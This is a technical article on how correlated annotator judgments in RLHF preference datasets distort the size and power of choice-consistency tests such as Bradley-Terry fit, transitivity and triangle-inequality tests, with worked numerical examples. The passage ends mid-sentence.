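# Dependence among annotator judgments and the validity of choice-consistency tests

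## Preference judgments, consistency tests and the assumption of independence

A preference judgment is a record of one person's choice between two options. Companies that build language models collect many such judgments because, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The people who make these choices, called annotators, are usually paid contractors. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then use the scores to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers also use preference judgments to rank finished models.

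A choice-consistency test is a statistical test of whether a set of choices fits a stated rule, for example that nobody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers C to A. Most such tests assume that judgments are independent. Annotators' judgments seldom are, and this dependence changes how often a test finds inconsistency where there is none and how often it misses real inconsistency.

### How annotators produce the data

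*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators first rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the designers then combine the rankings. They train a reward model on the result, and finally use the reward model to tune the language model. A consistency test concerns only the first two steps.

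Projects collect annotators' judgments in quite different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early "helpful and harmless" (HH) dataset. An annotator typed a message to a model, saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Each conversation typically gave about four judgments. The researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. Roughly 20 annotators produced about 80% of the data.

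OpenAI gave its annotators more direction for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors worked from detailed written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses gave 36 pairwise judgments. The researchers found these "very correlated within each labeling task", and when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training unit fixed the overfitting, but it does not show how much less information 36 pairs from one ranking provide than 36 pairs from 36 people.

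Researchers usually pool the judgments of all annotators after collecting them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the convention, in which each record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's name, and researchers treat the labels as samples from a single preference relation for the whole population.

The number of judgments per annotator varies widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares HH with PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and many models, and with its own Community Alignment dataset. Studies of media other than text often rely on only a few people, as did *WorldJen* (2026), which ranks video generators, and *The urban right to AI* (2026), which collected choices between images for a project on public space. The last column below is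 calculated by division.

| Dataset | Judgments | Annotators | Mean per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
| WorldJen | 2,696 | 7 | 385 |
| The urban right to AI | 42,235 | 18 | 2,346 |

The HH release has no annotator-level data, so nobody outside the project can group its judgments by person. They can do so for PRISM, because *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attaches a pseudonymous identifier to every conversation. But in both datasets only one annotator judged each prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd choice came from the person or the prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, and on those prompts an analyst can begin to distinguish the two.

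### Why anyone tests for consistency

Reward models usually rest on a single utility scale: each answer has one number, and the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers i and j have utilities u_i and u_j, then

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)).

An answer one unit above its rival wins about 73% of the time. Put differently, the log-odds of choosing i over j equal u_i − u_j, and this gives a direct check. Add up the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, and the utilities cancel:

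(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry scale fits if and only if the log-odds of the pairwise choices sum to zero around every cycle of options. Engineers fit the model whether or not this condition holds, so they need a test to find out whether the resulting scale describes the choices.

There are several rival accounts of what annotators might be doing instead. One is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of the best one. If both answers clear the bar, the one the annotator reads first wins, and the difference in quality stops mattering. (Survey researchers use the same word for answering with little effort, which is a separate notion.)

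Another possible explanation for inconsistent choices is that the preferences are unstable or absent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without having a settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. They argue that this happens most with questions about values, and they accept that many plain comparisons of quality are probably sound. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A researcher who mistakes random variation for inconsistency, and removes annotators because of it, could therefore change the dataset a lot.

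*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes true cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is politer, and C to A because C is much shorter. Each choice has a reason, but no scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three choices.

Passing a consistency test does not show that an annotator's choices reflect only their considered judgment. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also considers annotators who attend to only part of what they compare. When attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds generally fail to cancel. But a steady habit, such as always leaning towards concise answers, fits a single scale, and the fitted values then combine the habit with whatever the annotator would have concluded on reflection.

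### The terms of a statistical test

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the annotators' choices among three summaries fit a single utility scale.

The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Analysts pick a nominal level, usually 5%, and hope the size matches it. If a test flagged 120 out of 1,000 datasets whose annotators all chose by one scale, its size would be 12%, even if the nominal level was 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. If the annotators' choices formed a cycle and the test flagged 600 out of 1,000 such datasets, its power would be 60%.

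Judgments of a pair are independent and identically distributed (iid) when each is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. Judgments from two hundred randomly picked strangers, who each judge the pair once under the same conditions, come close to this. Stationarity requires choice probabilities to stay the same throughout the study. An annotator violates it by picking the more detailed answer 70% of the time in the first hour and 50% in the fourth.

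A cluster is a group of judgments that share a source of variation, such as everything one annotator judged or the 36 pairs from one ranking. The intraclass correlation, written rho, is the correlation between two judgments in the same cluster. It is zero if knowing one of an annotator's choices does not help predict the next beyond what the pooled data show, and one if each annotator always answers the same way but annotators differ from one another.

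The null hypothesis of a consistency test usually assumes both that choices follow one ordering of the options and that the noise is iid. A violation of either assumption can lead to rejection. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this hypothesis on language models' own choices and rejects it for every model and dataset it examines. The iid assumption is fairly easy to defend for a language model that starts each query afresh, but harder to defend for a person who has just judged 300 pairs, because earlier judgments can affect later ones.

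### Three meanings of independence

People who call judgments "independent" may mean any of three things.

*No influence between annotators* means that the work is organised so that annotators sit apart, do not see each other's answers and do not confer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that three to five independent annotators judged each sample, and "independent" is most naturally read there in this sense.

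*Independence given annotator and item* means that once an analyst knows who made a judgment and which pair they judged, the other judgments give no further information about it. This assumption fails if an annotator sees a pair again, remembers the earlier answer and repeats it.

*Independence in the pooled data* means that judgments behave as separate draws even after the annotators' names are removed. Tests on pooled data require this kind of independence.

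Annotators can work in complete isolation while their pooled judgments are heavily dependent. Suppose they choose between a detailed and a brief answer on many similar prompts. Half of them pick the detailed answer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Nobody talks to anybody, and each choice is a new toss of that annotator's own loaded coin, so there is no influence between annotators, and judgments are independent given annotator and item. In the pool, the detailed answer wins half the time. Now take two judgments by the same randomly chosen annotator. The chance that both favour the detailed answer is

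½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41,

whereas independent draws from the pool would give 0.5² = 0.25. The intraclass correlation is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. All of it comes from the fact that the same person answered twice.

The correlation disappears if a new annotator makes each judgment. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) models this case by drawing an annotator at random for each query, recording one choice and hiding who made it. The judgments are independent even though the annotators have different reward functions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and explains it as "no annotator effects". This confuses differences between annotators with dependence between judgments, since annotators can differ without causing dependence if no one judges twice. Their differences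 can still prevent a single Bradley-Terry scale from fitting the data, because averaging several people's Bradley-Terry probabilities does not generally produce probabilities that fit the model.

Judgments can also become dependent during processing, after the annotators have finished. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments for each sample that agreed most with one another, and dropped samples where even those three were far apart. They report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance), and give this filtering as one reason. The annotators may well have worked alone, but whether a judgment was kept depended on what the other annotators had chosen.

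### Where dependence comes from and what it does to a test

Four sources of dependence matter most in annotation:

- Annotator clusters arise because each person brings the same tastes and habits to every pair they judge.
- Repeated items tie judgments together through memory, a risk in checks like that of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where each annotator judged 30 pairs of paintings again after at least ten other pairs.
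- Fatigue and drift shift the choice probabilities as annotators tire or learn, though *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) considers the shift in attention within a session likely to be small when sessions typically last under about ten minutes.
- Shared guidelines push many annotators in the same direction at once, sometimes by design, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where 16 annotators had to match reference answers at least 80% of the time before they could start.

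Dependence often, though not always, makes a test too likely to reject a true null hypothesis. Suppose the annotators each lean 90% or 10% towards detailed answers, and the population as a whole splits evenly, as the null hypothesis states. With 100 judgments from 100 people, a test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of the time. With ten judgments from each of ten people, the same test rejects close to half the time, because a random group of ten will often contain six or seven who lean the same way.

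Dependence has the opposite effect on a test of whether the order of the answers matters. Suppose 100 of these annotators judge a pair twice, once with the detailed answer listed first and once with it listed second. Each annotator's taste affects both judgments, so it cancels when they are compared. An analyst who treats the two sets of 100 judgments as coming from unrelated people therefore overestimates the noise, and the nominal 5% test gives a false alarm fewer than two times in a thousand. But if being listed first really adds five percentage points to an answer's chance of being chosen, that test detects the effect only about one time in five, while a test that pairs each annotator's two judgments detects it about two times in three.

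Dependence can also hide inconsistency completely. A single ranking of nine responses cannot contain a cycle, so the 36 pairs derived from it are transitive however confused the annotator was. Pooling annotators' judgments can hide real cycles too. If half the annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the reverse cycle, every pair in the pooled data splits evenly. Three options of equal utility would fit those shares perfectly, so the annotators' inconsistency can be detected only if the data show who made each judgment.

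## What the main consistency tests measure and where they use independence

Consistency tests define consistency differently. One test rejects whenever choices depart from the Bradley-Terry formula, while another rejects only if no mixture of people with ordinary rankings could have produced them. The same dataset can therefore fail the first test and pass the second. In the formulas below, P(ab) is the probability that A wins a judgment between A and B.

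### The null hypotheses

Bradley-Terry is the strictest null hypothesis in common use. Its log-odds cancel around every cycle of options, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the same condition as a product rule:

P(ab) P(bc) P(ca) = P(ac) P(cb) P(ba).

The left side is the chance that three independent judgments form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the chance that they form one in the other direction. Under this rule, the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the probability for the third. If A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), then A must beat C about 86% of the time (odds of 6 to 1).

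A single utility scale is a slightly looser hypothesis. Each option still has one number, but the curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability can have any shape, as long as a larger difference never lowers the probability. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates this curve from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose annotators follow a cumulative normal curve, so that an option with a one-unit advantage wins 84.1% of the time and one with a two-unit advantage wins 97.7%. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the one-unit figure predicts 96.6% for two units. With enough data, a test would reject Bradley-Terry even though a single scale describes these annotators perfectly. The gap is small, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and Bradley-Terry models usually fit similarly in practice.

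Strong stochastic transitivity drops the scale and keeps a ranking. If P(ab) and P(bc) are both at least ½, it requires

P(ac) ≥ max(P(ab), P(bc)).

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked option does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against any given opponent. Choices among four options can meet this condition and still fit no scale. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, C beats D 60%, A beats C 85%, B beats D 90% and A beats D 95%. These rates meet the condition. On any scale, the gap between A and B must be wider than the gap between C and D, because A beats B more often than C beats D. Adding the gap between B and C to both shows that the gap between A and C must be wider than the gap between B and D. But B beats D more often than A beats C, so no scale fits, whatever curve converts gaps into win rates.

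Weak stochastic transitivity concerns majorities only. If P(ab) and P(bc) are both at least ½, then P(ac) must be at least ½ as well. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, object that this treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same thing. They recommend the triangle inequalities instead:

P(ab) + P(bc) − P(ac) ≤ 1 for any three options.

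The triangle inequalities follow from assuming that every judgment comes from some ranking, though the ranking may differ between annotators or change from one occasion to the next. Each ranking can be given a score by adding 1 if A is above B, adding 1 if B is above C, and subtracting 1 if A is above C. The score is at most 1, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A is also above C. An average of these scores is also at most 1, so any mixture of rankings satisfies the inequality. For up to five options, the converse is also true, so choice probabilities that satisfy every triangle inequality could have come from some mixture of rankings. With six or more options, the probabilities must also satisfy further conditions.

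Strong stochastic transitivity implies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequalities, but neither of these implies the other. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C only 60%, the majorities are transitive, but the triangle sum is 1.2, above the limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible choice probabilities each condition allows. They found that the triangle inequalities are stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, contrary to what some researchers had thought. With three options, weak stochastic transitivity allows 75% of the space and the triangle inequalities 67%. With five options, the figures are 12% and 5%.

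### Three groups with different rankings

Suppose a third of annotators rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. If everyone chooses by their own ranking without error, two-thirds of annotators will choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. The majority preferences then form a cycle even though no individual annotator's preferences do, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

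| Null hypothesis | Check in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | The two products are 8/27 and 1/27, and should be equal | Fails |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(ac) is 1/3, and should be at least 2/3 | Fails |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(ac) is 1/3, and should be at least 1/2 | Fails |
| Triangle inequality | 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and should be at most 1 | Holds, exactly at the limit |

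A single scale of any shape fails too, since it would imply strong stochastic transitivity.

A rejection therefore means different things under different null hypotheses. Rejecting Bradley-Terry shows that no logistic scale fits the pooled choices, which is useful to an engineer about to fit one. The cause could be a differently shaped curve, a mixture of people or real cycles within people. Rejecting weak stochastic transitivity shows that the majorities form a cycle, but an analyst looking for "inconsistent" annotators to remove would find none here. Of these results, only a violation of the triangle inequalities rules out the possibility that every judgment followed some ranking.

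Passing the triangle test is weaker evidence than failing it, because opposite cycles can offset each other in pooled data. If two thirds of annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest had the reverse cycle, the shares would be the same as in the table and the triangle inequality would still hold.

### Testing for a cyclic part

Singh and Davidov (2026) designed the test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* for graded judgments, in which annotators report how strongly they prefer one option to another. Singh and Davidov model each judgment as the average strength of preference for that pair plus an error. They split these averages into a linear part, where each pair's value is the difference between the two options' scores, and a cyclic part, made up of preferences around loops of options, which no scores can reproduce. The null hypothesis is that the cyclic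 part is zero.

Suppose annotators on average prefer A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 points and A to C by 2 points. On a single scale, A should beat C by 5. The test works as follows:

1. Find the scores that come closest to the averages by least squares. Here they put A ahead of B by 2, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 3, so they miss each pair by 1 point.
2. Square each miss, multiply it by the number of judgments of that pair, and add up the results. With ten judgments per pair, the statistic is 10 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 30.
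3. Compare the statistic with its distribution under the null hypothesis, which is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables (chi-squares). The number of terms is the number of pairs minus the number of options plus one, which in this case is one.

When annotators have judged every pair equally often, each weight equals the error variance σ². If σ² is 4, the statistic divided by σ² is 7.5, which exceeds the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the test rejects. It rejects because the preference for A over C is too weak to fit the scale, even though the averages put A above B above C with no cycle. Singh and Davidov warn that lack of fit need not mean intransitivity.

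The test uses independence when it treats the errors as iid with variance σ². The average of n judgments then has variance σ²/n, and the averages for different pairs are independent of one another. If each pair's ten judgments instead came from a couple of annotators, and this doubled the variance of each average, the right divisor would be 8 instead of 4, the result would be 3.75, and the test would no longer reject. Estimating σ² from the scatter of judgments around each pair's average makes the problem worse, because similar judgments scatter less and the estimate comes out too low.

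The usual baseline is a test that Kendall and Smith published in 1940. It takes the majority choice in each pair and counts circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The count ignores the size of each majority, and it needs a sensible benchmark. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise the related practice of calling people intransitive only if their choices contain more cycles than random choice would produce. With five options, 904 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices contain a cycle, so somebody who tossed a coin for every pair would count as transitive by this standard.

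In simulations with 30 options, ten judgments of every pair and two overlapping cycles, the Kendall-Smith test detected the cycles 7.8% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A version that uses the strength of preference around each triple detected them 49.6% of the time, and Singh and Davidov's new test 81.8%. Singh and Davidov also compared their test with one that is given the cycles' locations in advance. For three weak cycles, this informed test had a power of 70.9%, against 36.6% for theirs. In a simulation with stronger cycles, they gave the informed test the wrong locations, and its power was only 34.8%, while their test detected the cycles almost every time.

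Power drops sharply when the number of judgments varies widely across pairs. In one simulation, most pairs had only two or three judgments, and the cycle lay among the few pairs with ten or more. The standard statistic detected the cycle 10.7% of the time, while versions restricted to the well-sampled pairs detected it nearly 70% of the time. All these simulations used independent errors, so their figures do not carry over directly to clustered judgments.

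The test also needs closed loops of comparisons. In Anthropic's HH data, each reply appeared in only one comparison, so there are no loops to test.

Singh and Davidov analysed nine seasons of National Basketball Association games. They rejected the linear model in every season, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.0002 in all the others. Using a deliberately liberal method, they found that 12 of the league's 30 teams were involved in cycles in 2023–24. The cycles persisted only weakly between seasons. About half of the teams in a cycle one season were in one the next, compared with 39% of the other teams.

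The rejections are strong evidence against a linear model with iid errors, but weaker evidence of cycles. Home advantage, injuries and trades change a team's prospects from game to game, and the model has no term for any of them. Two teams that meet mostly in November play under different conditions from two that meet mostly in March, and such differences can produce large residuals even if no team has an advantage against a particular opponent. Annotators who tire over a long session could cause the same problem.

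Most annotators only pick a winner, without grading their preference. For such data, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the difference in scores with the Bradley-Terry probability and comparing it with the share of judgments each option won. Their early experiments went well, but they do not consider the method fully satisfactory because it does not properly account for the yes-or-no form of the data. This version also relies on independence in the same place, since the variance of a share is p(1 − p)/n only if the n judgments are independent draws.

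### Testing the triangle inequalities

An analyst who wants to test the triangle inequalities starts by checking whether the observed shares satisfy them. If they do, the fit is perfect and the test ends there. If they do not, the analyst looks for the choice probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities and make the observed choices as likely as possible. The test statistic compares the likelihood L at that point with the likelihood at the observed shares:

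G² = 2 [ln L(observed shares) − ln L(best fit within the inequalities)].

The best fit lies on the edge of the permitted region, so G² should be compared with a mixture of chi-square distributions instead of the usual single one. The mixture's weights depend on the shape of the region near the best fit. In the simplest case, with one inequality at its limit, G² is zero half the time and follows a chi-square with one degree of freedom the other half, so the 5% cut-off is 2.71.

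The choice of reference distribution can reverse a conclusion. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity, and testing for such violations raises the same kind of boundary problem. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with an appropriate distribution, only one of the violations was statistically significant.

Independence enters when the analyst writes down L. With five options there are ten pairs, so one person's complete set of choices can take 1,024 forms, and a model that gives each form its own probability has 1,023 free parameters. Regenwetter and colleagues reduce these to ten by treating the number of wins in each pair as a separate binomial count:

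L ∝ the product over all pairs of P(ab)^(wins for A) × (1 − P(ab))^(wins for B).

This formula assumes that repeated judgments of the same pair are independent of each other, and that judgments of different pairs are too. To make these assumptions more plausible, researchers are advised to put unrelated choices (decoys) between the ones that matter, stop people from going back to earlier answers, and test each person separately instead of pooling everyone's answers.

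The three-group example shows what happens when judgments of different pairs are not independent. Suppose 100 annotators from these groups each judge all three pairs. An annotator with the ranking A, B, C contributes 1 + 1 − 1 to the triangle sum, one with B, C, A contributes 0 + 1 − 0, and one with C, A, B contributes 1 + 0 − 0. Every annotator contributes 1, so the observed sum, which averages these contributions, is exactly 1 in every sample, however many people come from each group. The binomial formula implies that the sum should vary with a standard error of about 0.08 and exceed 1 in roughly half of all samples, but it never does, so a nominal 5% test never gives a false alarm here.

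The same mismatch leaves the test with little power. If five of the 100 annotators really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the sum would rise to about 1.05, well within the range of noise under the binomial formula. The pooled test would almost never reject, even though the individual records would contain five complete cycles.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the method to 18 people who chose repeatedly among three sets of five gambles, which gave 54 datasets. The tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity in three datasets, but did not reject the triangle inequalities in any of those three. They rejected the triangle inequalities clearly in two other datasets, both from one participant, and marginally in one more. A 5% test should reject two or three of 54 true null hypotheses, so neither result is good evidence of intransitivity. However, other researchers have disputed whether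 these repeated choices were independent.

### Swapping the order

Satisficing can pass all of the tests above. Let q_A be the probability that A is good enough for an annotator, and let q_B be the same for B. A satisficing annotator who reads A first takes it with probability q_A, and otherwise takes B. If B comes first, A wins only when B is not good enough, which has probability 1 − q_B. When the order is random, A's overall chance of winning is

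½ q_A + ½ (1 − q_B) = ½ + ½ (q_A − q_B).

This depends only on the difference between q_A and q_B. Satisficing annotators therefore fit a single utility scale perfectly, with q as the utility, as long as the analysis ignores the order of the answers.

A swap test checks whether the order of the answers affects which one wins. The analyst shows each pair in both orders equally often and counts how often the first-listed answer wins. If order has no effect, A wins with the same probability p in either position. The first-listed answer then wins with probability p in one order and 1 − p in the other, which averages to ½ however good the two answers are. Under satisficing, the average is (q_A + q_B)/2 instead.

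Under this formula, the share is exactly ½ when q_A and q_B add up to 1, so the test cannot detect satisficing. With stricter annotators, the share falls below ½ because they reject most first answers and settle for whatever comes next. The test should therefore allow for deviations from ½ in both directions.

An excess of first-listed wins does not prove satisficing either, because an annotator who habitually clicks the left-hand button also produces one. If satisficing is the cause, the excess should be largest when both answers are good and should shrink or reverse when both are poor. An excess caused by a clicking habit should depend less on whether the answers are good enough. This reasoning assumes that annotators read the answers in the order listed, which the analyst usually cannot observe.

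To decide whether the share f of first-listed wins is too far from ½, the analyst divides the difference by the standard error of a proportion:

z = (f − ½) / √(f(1 − f)/n).

The denominator relies on independence because it treats the n judgments as n separate draws. If annotators have their own position habits, each person's judgments tend to favour one side, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives and false alarms become more common. If each annotator sees both orders, the true standard error can instead be smaller, and the test loses power. Memory can hide an order effect altogether. If an annotator picks A because it came first, then remembers that choice and repeats it when the order changes, the first-listed answer gets one win and one loss.

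### A Bradley-Terry test that includes order

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, treat "A listed first" and "B listed first" as two different comparisons. Their null hypothesis requires that the product of the choice probabilities around any cycle be the same in both directions, as in Bradley-Terry, and that A's chance of beating B be the same in both listing orders. Their test estimates a distance that adds a term for each condition, so an analyst cannot tell from a rejection alone whether the annotators' choices violated the cycle condition or depended on listing order.

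A minimax analysis measures a test by its worst case. With n options and k judgments per comparison, the smallest deviation a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), and no test can do better than this rate when the data cover every pair. Detecting deviations half as large therefore takes four times as many judgments of each comparison. The proof of this rate assumes that all judgments are mutually independent.

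The same assumption appears in the test statistic, which needs an estimate of p², the square of the probability that an option wins. If the option won Z out of k judgments, Makur and Singh use

Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)),

the fraction of all pairs of judgments in which the option won both times. Two independent judgments both favour the option with probability p², so the estimate is correct on average. Two judgments by the same annotator do so more often (0.41 against 0.25 for the annotators who lean 90% or 10% towards detailed answers). The statistic counts that difference as a departure from Bradley-Terry, and collecting more judgments from the same people does not make it go away.

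## Many judgments from each annotator

Bradley and Terry illustrated their model in 1952 with two people who tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Each taster compared every pair of diets five times, so the 30 judgments came from only two people. Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that the first diet won one of its ten comparisons with the first taster and seven of ten with the second. In the pooled data the diets look about equal, with a chi-square of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom. But a test of whether the two tasters have different preferences gives a chi-square above 8, against a 5% cut-off of 5.99.

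### Why one annotator's judgments resemble each other

Personal taste is the most obvious reason that one annotator's judgments are dependent. An annotator who likes short answers will favour a terse system on one prompt after another. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs. Knowing Italian well raised Milan's utility for a student by about 1.0, as large as the gap between London, the most popular overall, and Stockholm, the least popular. This preference affects all five of the student's comparisons that include Milan.

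Severity matters most when annotators score answers one at a time, because a severe annotator gives every answer a lower mark. In a direct comparison, severity lowers both answers equally and cancels out, unless the annotator satisfices by choosing the first answer that seems good enough. Severity then favours the second-listed answer, because a severe annotator is more likely to reject the first.

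An annotator's habits can link judgments that have nothing else in common. Someone who tends to click the left-hand answer does so whether the question is about cooking or tax. Someone who takes length as a sign of effort will favour the longer answer on both topics.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such personal patterns are. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify who had produced an annotation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier could use the wording of the explanations, which bare choices lack, so these percentages cannot be converted into a value of rho. They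 do show that a pattern too weak to identify someone reliably from one annotation can be very clear across 50.

### The design effect

Weak correlations add up in the variance of an average too. Suppose each judgment has variance σ², two judgments by the same annotator have correlation rho, and judgments by different annotators are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum of one annotator's m judgments contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rho × σ²:

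mσ² + m(m − 1) rho σ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1) rho].

If the judgments were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. Different annotators' judgments are independent of one another, so the same factor applies to the variance of the average of everyone's judgments.

With 50 judgments per annotator and rho = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The true standard error is therefore √3.45 = 1.86 times the one that an iid analysis gives. The usual cut-off of 1.96 iid standard errors is only about 1.06 true standard errors, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time.

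A rho of 0.05 is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the annotators pick one system's answer with probability p and the other half with probability 1 − p. The intraclass correlation, rho, is then (2p − 1)². It is about 0.05 when the two halves pick that system's answer 61% and 39% of the time, and about 0.3 when they pick it 77% and 23% of the time.

Dividing an annotator's number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments they are worth, so 50 judgments with a design effect of 3.45 are worth 14.5. As m grows, this number approaches 1/rho, so with rho = 0.05 one annotator's judgments are never worth more than 20 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) contains an extreme case, in which language models rated each item ten times. The correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and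 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Judgments from a person who sees a different prompt each time should be much less correlated.

Uneven workloads make the design effect larger than the average workload suggests. Because a prolific annotator affects more of the data, m should be the average workload weighted by judgments, Σm²/Σm. Anthropic's HH dataset has a mean of 1,473 judgments per annotator, but if 20 of its 115 annotators produced 80% of the judgments, and the work was even within each group, the weighted average is about 5,500. For a simple pooled figure, such as the share of judgments won by the left-hand answer, a rho of 0.01 would then give a design effect of about 56, and the 169,352 judgments would provide as much information as about 3,000 independent ones.

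### How the assignment of pairs changes the error

Many consistency tests combine the averages for several pairs. Annotators' tastes may then add up or cancel out, depending on who judged which pair.

Suppose researchers compare three systems, A, B and C, over many prompts, and annotators grade how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Annotator a's score for system i against system j is

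(u_i − u_j) + (u_ai − u_aj) + e.

Here u_i is the utility of system i for annotators in general, u_ai is annotator a's deviation from u_i, and e is noise that differs with every judgment. Cattelan describes a model by Böckenholt with the same structure, in which each person's utility for an option is a shared value plus a personal one.

Let V be the variance of the scores for a pair. Two scores by the same annotator for the same pair share the term (u_ai − u_aj) but have separate noise. Personal taste therefore accounts for rho × V of the variance, and noise for (1 − rho) × V.

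The test statistic T is the average score for A against B, plus the average for B against C, plus the average for C against A. Under the null hypothesis of a single linear scale, the utilities cancel in this sum, so T should be zero apart from random error. With n judgments of each pair, T has variance 3V/n if the judgments are iid.

**Different annotators for each pair.** Suppose one team judges only A against B, another only B against C, and a third only C against A. The team judging A against B may happen to include several people who like A. Nothing in the other two averages offsets this, because other people produced them. Each average has the full design effect, and so does their sum:

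variance of T = (3V/n) × [1 + (m − 1) rho].

With m = 50 and rho = 0.05, the variance computed by assuming iid judgments is too small by a factor of 3.45, so the nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time.

Comparisons between groups of annotators, such as age groups, carry the same risk, because each person belongs to only one group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 annotators each rated how offensive about 50 online comments were. Pei and Jurgens, who created the dataset, had found differences by annotators' background. The new analysis allowed each annotator a different average rating, and found no clear effect of any background characteristic by itself. Maurer and colleagues suggest that this adjustment may explain why the two analyses differ, though their model also contained many other variables.

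**Every annotator judges every pair.** Now suppose each annotator judges all three pairs equally often. Take somebody who likes A by 0.6 more than most people do and C by 0.4 less. Their taste adds 0.6 to their scores for A against B, 0.4 to B against C, and −1.0 to C against A. These add up to zero, as they do for any annotator:

(u_aA − u_aB) + (u_aB − u_aC) + (u_aC − u_aA) = 0.

Only noise is left in T, so its true variance is (3V/n) × (1 − rho). The iid analysis still includes the variance from personal taste, which makes its standard error too large. With rho = 0.3, the false-alarm rate is about 2% instead of 5%. The iid test also has less power. It detects a cycle about 68% of the time when a test with the right standard error would detect it 80% of the time.

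**Assignments in between.** Suppose an annotator makes x judgments of A against B, y of B against C and z of C against A, m in total. That person's tastes enter T in proportion to

u_aA(x − z) + u_aB(y − x) + u_aC(z − y),

so their effect depends only on how uneven the three counts are. If the personal terms are independent with equal variances, and everyone makes m judgments, the iid variance needs multiplying by

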